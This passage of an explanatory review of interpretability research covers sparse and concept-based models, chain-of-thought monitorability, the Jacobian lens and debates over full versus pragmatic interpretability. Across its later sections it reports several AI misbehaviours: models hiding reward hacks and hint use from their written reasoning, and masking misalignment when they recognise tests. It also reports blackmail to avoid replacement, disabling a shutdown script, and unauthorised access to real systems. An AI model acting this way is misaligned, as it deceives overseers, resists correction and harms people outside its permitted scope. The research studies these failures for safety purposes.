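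They therefore also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with a "bridge" at each layer that converts activations from either model into the other's. The training loss penalises conversion errors and changes in the output when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. The second penalty pushes the sparse model towards doing the same computation as the dense model at the same layer.

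In one test, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark from double to single and passed that change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. The tests show that the two models' signals partly correspond, but not that the dense model uses the sparse model's circuit.

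### Predictions made of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, introduced in 2020, first predicts concepts that people have named and then bases its answer on those alone. For example, it might decide whether a bird has a red breast and a short beak, then identify the species from those two answers. Nobody can list every concept needed to write text, so later versions added concepts that the model learns without labels.

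The largest test of this idea is Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters that Guide Labs, in *Steerling-8B* (2026), released in February. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits the final vector into three parts:

final vector = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model has more than 33,000 named concepts, ranging from broad topics to a sarcastic tone, and many more unnamed ones. Each concept has a fixed vector, which the model multiplies by how active the concept is. The model then adds these products together, so researchers can calculate each concept's contribution to a logit exactly.

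That exactness proves less than it seems to. Like the error terms in attribution graphs, the remainder is simply whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. To make the concepts matter, training sometimes drops the remainder and penalises the model for predicting the wrong concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model only has to detect a concept somewhere in the passage:

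chance that the concept appears = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at each token. With activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the chance is 0.6.

On average, the named and unnamed concepts together make up 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a logit, and the remainder makes up 12.4%. If the logit for "goal" gets 2.8 from named concepts, 4 from unnamed ones and 0.8 from the remainder, the concepts' combined share is 89%, but the named concepts' share is only 37%. The combined share can therefore be high even when people can't interpret most of the prediction.

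The names seem fairly good. In a small study, eight people rated how well names fitted lists of words associated with 34 concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. For the trained model, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept promotes most, and the average was 3.77.

A concept can still encode information that its name doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a "sports" concept could also encode gender. When they subtracted the concept for academic publishing, the model became more likely to produce unrelated words such as "breakpoints", so they changed the method to block this side effect. In a forum post about *Steerling-8B*, an early critic worried that the labelled concepts might not affect the output at all. The design ensures that any concept with a nonzero contribution does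 affect the output, but its name may not describe that effect.

The concept layer makes up only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. On average, the model scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because the amounts of compute differ, these scores don't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Smaller models trained with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of compute, give a better comparison. In standard next-token models, ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. In diffusion models, the reductions were 11% without it and 15% with it.

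Madsen and colleagues conclude that building a network to be explainable raises its loss by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. Their experiments suggest that this increase didn't grow over the range they tested. The explainable models improved more steeply with scale, but partly because the concept layer made up about 89% of the smallest ones and held them back. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 the researchers had predicted from the smaller models.

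### Writing the weights instead of training them

In November 2026, Mehta and colleagues gave an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 5.5, a small transformer and told it to write every weight in code and explain each change. The agent tested and revised the result 30 to 50 times. The instructions banned any form of training, and a second agent checked the logs for violations.

On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, all 26 of Opus's runs reached 100% accuracy on new examples. Half of these tasks needed no more than 166 parameters. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, A and B, Opus wrote a block that replaces them with |A − B| and the smaller of A and B. Applying the block repeatedly to 12 and 8 gives 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, then 4 and 0, so the answer is 4.

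Each step takes three ReLU neurons. Two compute |A − B|, as in the second exclusive-or network, and one way to get the smaller number is

min(A, B) = ReLU(A) − ReLU(A − B)

The model repeats the block 1,000 times, which is enough for three-digit numbers. We can predict from the mechanism that it would fail on 5,000 and 1, because 1,000 steps would only get it to 4,000 and 1.

Language was much harder. The agent's models did better than always giving the most common answer on three of four tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but not on recognising paraphrases. The best sentiment model uses 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a crude rule that counts positive words as negative when they follow a negation.

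To test whether the models were understandable, the researchers had an AI describe each one in at most 200 words, then asked a new session to rebuild the model from only that description and the task. All the rebuilt algorithmic models were 100% accurate, but a capable agent could solve those tasks without a description, so the models' size is more informative. Rebuilt models had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, while models built without the description had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the rebuilt models were about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

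The researchers also used the method to predict brain activity from images. In early visual areas, the written model did as well as AlexNet, a trained network. In later areas, which respond to categories such as faces and places, its predictions had a correlation of 0.317 with the measured activity, compared with 0.391 for AlexNet. Mehta and colleagues think the written model did worse there because the agent combines familiar, shallow operations, and nobody knows how to write deep networks this way.

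### Readable curves and sparser attention

Barez and colleagues list two other designs meant to make networks interpretable. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, every connection has its own learned curve instead of a single weight, and the nodes mostly just add. Multiplication of positive numbers, for example, needs only curves and addition:

xy = exp(ln x + ln y)

A researcher can plot the curves and try to recognise a formula. One curve is easy to read, but a large network would have millions of them. In the 2024 paper that introduced these networks, one with about 200 parameters predicted a property of mathematical knots with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78% for an ordinary network with about 300,000. But these networks were slower to train, and a later comparison using equal parameters or equal compute found that ordinary feed-forward networks were better at classifying images, text and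 audio.

Sparse-attention training penalises connections between tokens. In 2025, Florent Draye and colleagues used it to further train existing models with up to a billion parameters. The models kept their original loss while using less than 1% of their attention connections, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. Sparser attention makes it much easier to see where information came from, but the MLP layers stay as dense as before.

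### Do legible parts make a legible model?

As with neurons, every weight in a model could be readable and there could still be too many for anyone to read. Gao and colleagues accept that their method would produce "extremely large and complicated circuits" for complex behaviour in more capable models. In a comment on leogao's 2025 post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals.

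Steerling-8B avoids this problem by explaining much less. Its concepts show what goes into the last step of a prediction, but the transformer that computes how active each concept should be is as opaque as any other. If the model refuses a request because a "dangerous chemistry" concept is active, we still don't know what activated it. Madsen and colleagues say they guarantee answers only to specific questions and don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

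So far, the design that requires the least compute for large language models also leaves the most of their computation unexplained. The drawbacks of weight sparsity might still shrink. When Gao and colleagues made their models wider without adding nonzero weights, both the loss and the circuits improved. But they have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and the improvement is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

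The team that designed the sparse models doesn't expect them to replace ordinary ones. Leo Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside, which the team tolerates because the circuits are so clean. The team hopes to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3 and look for the same mechanisms in larger dense models. It also suggests bridging a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow set of prompts, such as ones that involve deception, which would take less work than explaining everything the model does. The published bridge experiments have covered only quotation marks and colons.

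## Can long chains of reasoning be explained from the inside?

Nearly all the circuits that researchers have traced explain the choice of a single token. But many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An agent may also run searches or edit files. Its final decision may depend on a sentence it wrote or a web page it read thousands of tokens earlier.

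### When the text becomes part of the computation

In a standard transformer, attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, but never back down to an earlier layer. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer only as the token the model outputs. Once a model has written "3² is 9", every layer can use the 9, so written reasoning serves as working memory as well as output.

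Chance also plays a part, because the program usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. The same prompt can lead to many different chains, so

chance of an answer = Σ (chance of a chain × chance of the answer given that chain)

Suppose a model writes "Wait, let me check" in 30% of its runs. It answers correctly 90% of the time when it does this and 40% of the time when it doesn't, so its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%. To explain one correct run in which it checked, we have to explain why checking helped and also accept that the model might easily not have checked. Nobody can add up all the possible chains, because 1,000 tokens with only two plausible choices for each give about 10³⁰¹ of them.

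An attribution graph covers one token and takes all the earlier text as given. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be B", a graph for the final answer, "B", may trace it back only to that phrase. Tracing it further back would require another graph for each earlier token of interest.

### Is the written reasoning already the explanation?

A model's written reasoning is much easier to read than its internal computation, but it can omit what influenced the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, according to 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), an article on a Japanese science site. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 39%. Claude's reasoning was about 1.4 times as long when it omitted the hint as when it mentioned it, so it wasn't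 simply saving space. The chains that omitted the hint often went through the options one by one, as if that had produced the answer.

The reasoning can still be useful evidence. The same article describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment on a form of cheating in which a model exits its tests early so that they appear to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions detected 60% of the cases, and one also given the reasoning detected 95%.

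However, training can make the written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, in a small training run separate from any production model. That run also put direct pressure on the written reasoning.

According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the first measure tracks the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. This was one small run,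 and at its end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks in its reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models, when asked to control what they write in their reasoning, were bad at it. This makes it less likely that they shape the text to mislead a reader. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

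Developers may be able to train in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this with mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the reasoning

If a response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict which it will be with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has provided 0.53 bits of information. Earlier training had made three models' reasoning harder to monitor, and the method improved monitoring in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without this problem. But text can predict an output without describing what caused it, so a high score doesn't mean the reasoning is faithful.

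### Finding the sentences that matter

Researchers can test how a sentence in a model's reasoning affects its answer by making the model write a different one. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy resampled a model's reasoning from the same point 100 times. They compared the final answers that followed a given sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. If, for example, 80% of the continuations with the original sentence reach a certain answer and only 45% of the others do, the sentence has a large effect on the answer.

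One of the test problems was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The sentence that most changed the outcome was a proposal to convert the number to decimal instead, which leads to the right answer, 19. Across many problems, sentences in which the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step tended to matter more than sentences that carried out a calculation.

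Researchers have blocked a model's attention to one sentence of its reasoning at a time and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. This gives a rough map of which steps depend on which, but it doesn't show what the later steps did with the information.

When a sentence is deleted, the model may bring the same idea back a few lines later, which hides the effect of the deletion, much as backup heads can hide the effect of removing a head. A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out. In a test where a model could resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced, its sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did so, though someone reading the transcript would probably have picked them as the motive. The study also examined hints that the reasoning never mentioned. These seemed to influence many sentences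 slightly rather than take effect at a single step.

### Reasoning that the model never writes down

Resampling can't find a reasoning step that the model doesn't write down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al., 2026) tested 14 models on questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in text first. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. The task length at which frontier models reach 50% accuracy has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval: 167 to 691 days). Some of the questions test recall, and Claude estimated many of the human times. The results show how much reasoning a model could leave out of its text, but don't imply that models are hiding anything.

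OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to be able to do much more reasoning without writing it down than its predecessors. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (September 2026) reported safety researchers' concern that the model reasons less in visible text. In one informal test, models had to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number, answering in one word with no written reasoning. Astra was right 20 times out of 20, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 6 times out of 20.

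Models seem to be getting better at reasoning without writing it down partly because they are getting better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which falls as prediction improves, is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. draganover (2026) collects evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning can later do more without written reasoning. This makes sense because a model can't write notes to itself while predicting someone else's text. To predict what follows "36+59=", it has to do the sum internally.

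Architecture may matter too. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which reuses its layers before producing a token. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls this technique "recurrent depth". Each pass through the layers sends a vector of thousands of numbers to the next, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

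In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without writing out the steps. They also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

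### Reading a layer with the Jacobian lens

If the reasoning isn't in the text, researchers have to look for it in the activations. The logit lens treats a middle layer's vector as if it were the final one, which works badly in early layers, because later layers change how the model represents things. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the vector at one layer would change the final vectors at that position and all later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

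Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t
lens(hℓ) = softmax(U · norm(Jℓhℓ))

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and U is the unembedding matrix. If Jℓ leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Suppose a layer represents "seven" as (1, 0), and later layers typically turn that vector into (0, 1), the direction that produces the token "seven". The logit lens compares (1, 0) directly with (0, 1) and gets a score of 0, while the J-lens first converts (1, 0) to (0, 1) and gets a score of 1.

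Averaging separates a vector's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect on any one prompt. But if the vector raises a token's logit in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average is zero and the lens misses the effect.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 without writing the calculation down. Partway through "crookedly", the lens readout went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers, it switched to the rest of the word. The lens shows the result of each step, but not how the model squared 3 or subtracted 2.

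### A workspace of unspoken words

Only a few J-lens directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for everything that can be represented by adding together positive amounts of a few of these directions, typically up to 25. They compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

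The first tests examined what the model reports. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" component with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model named rugby. This isn't very surprising, since the method selects directions for their effect on output.

A better test split the model's full representation of a concept in two. The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of its variance. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size and swapped each one between concepts:

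| What they swapped | New concept reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside it | 5% |

Also stopping the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers reduced the effect of the part outside the J-space to zero. So a small part of the representation seems to determine what the model can report.

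There is good evidence that the model uses the representations in its J-space even when it isn't reporting on them. When researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. During safety evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens, and removing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise hadn't. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without an interruption, and removing the newly acquired concepts largely undid the improvement.

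But the model also uses plenty of information that the lens doesn't show. Sonnet 4.5 supplied an adjective where a passage called for one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked which part of speech came next. So an auditor who finds no sign of deception in the lens can't rule out that something deceptive is influencing the output.

The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The limit of 25 directions is somewhat arbitrary. The main experiments used Claude models, though J-lens readouts for open models are available on Neuronpedia. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress, and some later findings were responses to their questions.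 Their outside scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication.

The comparison with the brain is also limited. In global workspace theory, signals circulate in loops and specialised processes compete for the workspace, whereas the J-space operates within a single pass through the layers. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Descriptions in plain language

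A list of words can't show much about how the words relate. "Test" and "fake" could mean that the model suspects a test is fake, or that it is reading about fake tests. Several methods instead have a language model describe an activation in sentences. Barez and colleagues cover two of them, Patchscopes and LatentQA. Patchscopes uses the original model. A researcher might write a prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat, hello → hello, x →", and replace the activation at "x" with the one under study. The model then continues the prompt with whatever it can decode from that activation. LatentQA fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations.

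In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn Claude's activations into text. The text has to contain enough information to reconstruct the activation, as the active entries of a sparse autoencoder do. According to Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026), a news analysis written by an AI model, the autoencoders revealed reasoning that Claude had not put into words, including signs that it recognised when it was being evaluated.

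Good reconstruction still wouldn't prove that every statement in the description is true, because the describing model can add information that the activation doesn't contain. For example, if an activation represents only Dallas and someone asks the describing model which state capital it relates to, the describing model could answer "Austin" even if the original model had never inferred that.

One way to check a description of a model's activations is to add a known concept to them and see whether it appears in the description. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude's reports about itself this way. While Claude read a prompt, they added the J-lens direction for a concept such as "lightning", then asked whether it detected an injected thought. In most trials, Claude named the right concept. Another check is to remove what the description mentions and see whether the model's behaviour changes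 as predicted. Descriptions of activations from an untrained model, or from an unrelated prompt, would show how much the describing model makes up.

A description that passes these checks identifies what the model was representing at one point in a long chain. If it shows that the model had recognised a test, a researcher would still have to trace which earlier text led to that recognition and how that recognition affected the later decision. This requires finding circuits at many positions, linked by attention, which attribution graphs do not explain.

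## Should researchers still aim for a full explanation?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped treating complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. Anthropic's team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, still thinks a full explanation is worth pursuing. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks researchers who seek one misunderstand what kind of systems neural networks are.

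### The case for full understanding

Gao gives two main reasons in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presents as his personal opinion. One is that the same behaviour can have very different causes. A model that passes every safety test might have the goals its developers wanted, or it might be scheming, which means behaving well only until it can safely pursue other goals. Gao compares studying such a model from the outside to debugging a program with print statements. Each print statement reveals a little, and the programmer can easily draw the wrong conclusion from the combined results. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

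The other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will still work on a new model. Gao compares developers without this knowledge to someone who gets broken software running again by toggling settings, without knowing when it will next fail.

"Full understanding" has no precise definition, but Gao argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it. They can check how well a model works when its activations are generated from written explanations, or when only a circuit is left running. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. They also have little incentive to use stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier test.

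As evidence of progress, Gao compares old circuits with new ones. The attention heads in the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John have 1,664 channels in total. Weight-sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained those models specifically to be easier to interpret. He thinks better tests could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and that studying it would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

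One commenter on the post thought the goal was unattainable. They argued that no one could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that being certain of the answer to even one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. They saw little difference between Gao's approach and a pragmatic one if Gao would settle for more reliable answers. But they still wanted some researchers to pursue the goal.

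Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a related goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would probably reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and its vulnerability to jailbreaks. He bet that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, and that a complete list wouldn't by itself show anyone how to make a model safer.

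Anthropic could still meet its target without fully explaining a model, because detecting most problems is a more modest aim. But the target date is close, and the company's interpretability team still describes better monitoring of models' activations as an urgent need.

### Two laboratories change course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained Google DeepMind's change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now start from a safety problem and choose a "proxy task", a test on current models that measures progress on the problem. Then they try the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probing and steering, and turn to complicated ones only if these fail.

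The change came partly from their experience with sparse autoencoders, which they studied for much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely an autoencoder copied activations, but they couldn't say what anyone could do with a somewhat smaller error. They learned much more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests. They still consider sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody was looking for.

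The DeepMind team can't rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time, and doesn't want everyone to stop trying. But it disagrees with Gao about where to start. Gao wants to understand small models first and then move on to larger ones. The DeepMind team holds studies of toy models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because their results may be quirks that don't carry over to frontier models.

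Success on a proxy task can also be misleading. A lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly designed test and miss every case of strategic deception. The team therefore recommends repeatedly checking whether success on the task would still mean progress on the real problem.

AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment to asking researchers to explain in advance how their work will help, which he said discourages the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind researchers disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but they expect too many people to pursue it rather than too few.

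*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection. It argues that looking inside a model takes more effort than testing it from the outside, so if both kinds of work are judged by the same score, only the work that raises the score will survive. Two monitors that catch the same number of lies would count as equally good, even if only one helped explain why the model lies.

Nanda has become more pessimistic about the original goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

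*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Reading what models write may catch fewer problems as they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems, and to predict how training will affect their behaviour. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise from their training, but this research no longer depends on breaking the whole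 model into parts.

Large companies are still interested in detailed explanations. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.

### The sceptical case

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that AI models, like the weather and the brain, are complex systems whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions, so studying their smallest parts is the wrong way to understand them. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

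They also point out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A simplified explanation would also tend to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field's record supports them. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but on another dataset it responded most strongly to different sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, the parts they had found worked less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise saliency maps, which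 highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers gave layers of the network random weights.

Some of this evidence doesn't count against mechanistic work. Saliency maps are a form of attribution and aren't meant to describe a mechanism. The Chinchilla result is more relevant because it shows that even months of work on one task can produce an explanation that holds only for a narrow range of prompts.

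Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering over tracing neurons and circuits. Researchers using this approach look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them, for example to make a model more honest. In practice, this is close to the steering that DeepMind's team recommends. The sceptics and the pragmatists disagree more about what the past decade of research achieved than about which methods to try next.

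Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers several doubts of this kind. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. He also argues that the work has already been useful. For instance, the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, and studying how transformers represent word order helped engineers increase the amount of text the models can handle.

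Potts finds it harder to answer the charge that interpretability hasn't made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to fail eventually.

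### What partial understanding has achieved

The case that DeepMind's team finds most convincing dates from shortly after Potts wrote. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that represented its awareness of being tested, subtracted it, and ran the tests again. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

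Researchers found this out without understanding the whole model. But the 8% isn't a precise estimate of how the model would behave outside a test. Steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher, and subtracting a direction might also change something else that affects behaviour. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for simple methods, since plain steering had worked better than more complex techniques. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped would find cleaner directions, did no better than steering.

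In an auditing exercise that Amodei describes, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help an audit, but not that the auditors needed them.

Sometimes reading the model's text is enough to explain its behaviour. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. It occasionally did this even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion over two instructions it couldn't both follow. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They stopped there, without examining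 its activations.

Recent incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models show how the two kinds of evidence can complement each other. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic identified the incidents by searching transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a relevant set. A later search covered about 481 million, selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

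The transcripts show what Claude did, but not whether it still believed it was in a simulation. A model that mistakes a real company for a practice target has a different problem from one that knows the target is real and attacks anyway. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) raises a similar question about tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Lindsey says such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking", which makes them a natural use for interpretability.

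### Handing the work to AI agents

AI agents could weaken one objection to full explanations, which is that they take too much labour. Tigges and colleagues have already used agents to experiment on neurons and write descriptions, and Cammarata hopes that researchers can test explanations "at agentic scale".

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons. If each took ten minutes to study, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 38 years, while a thousand AI agents working around the clock would need just over three days. But those neurons form about 105 billion pairs. At ten minutes each, the same thousand agents would need about 2,000 years to study every pair, and that excludes larger groups. Most pairs probably don't matter, so the agents would need a good way to decide which ones to study.

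Agents can also run the tests that check their descriptions, which makes it easier to look for failures as well as successes. But even if automation produced an accurate archive of millions of descriptions, no person could read it all, and people would need another AI to search it and answer their questions. ARC accepts explanations that no person can follow, as long as they produce accurate estimates. People who want an explanation so that they don't have to trust AI would gain less from such an archive, because they would still have to trust the AI that answers their questions.

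### Does a short enough explanation exist?

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size is strong if an explanation has to fit in a paragraph. But a longer explanation could still be useful, just as an engineer can look up the relevant part of an aircraft when something breaks without keeping the entire aircraft in mind. A network's mechanism may also be much simpler than the information it uses, as the instructions for finding a word in a dictionary are short however many words the dictionary contains.

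This doesn't completely answer the objection. To predict what a model will do, we need to know the facts it has memorised as well as how it retrieves them. We also need to know the exceptions, and a model may have a great many.

Potts's point that networks are deterministic doesn't settle the matter either, because some deterministic systems have no known shortcut for predicting their behavior. *The limited upside of interpretability* suggests that an advanced AI interacting with the world would probably be like this, so the most efficient way to predict it would usually be to run it. Simpler high-level models might still reliably predict some, but not all, of its behavior.

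The evidence so far is mixed. A few equations can describe the modular-addition network's mechanism, and six neurons account for most of how Llama 3.1 8B continues a sentence after "an". Yet ARC still can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters. A large model may well have some behaviours with short explanations and others without. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post also suggested that every small region of the input space might have its own explanation, with no single explanation covering them all.

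### Is part of an explanation enough?

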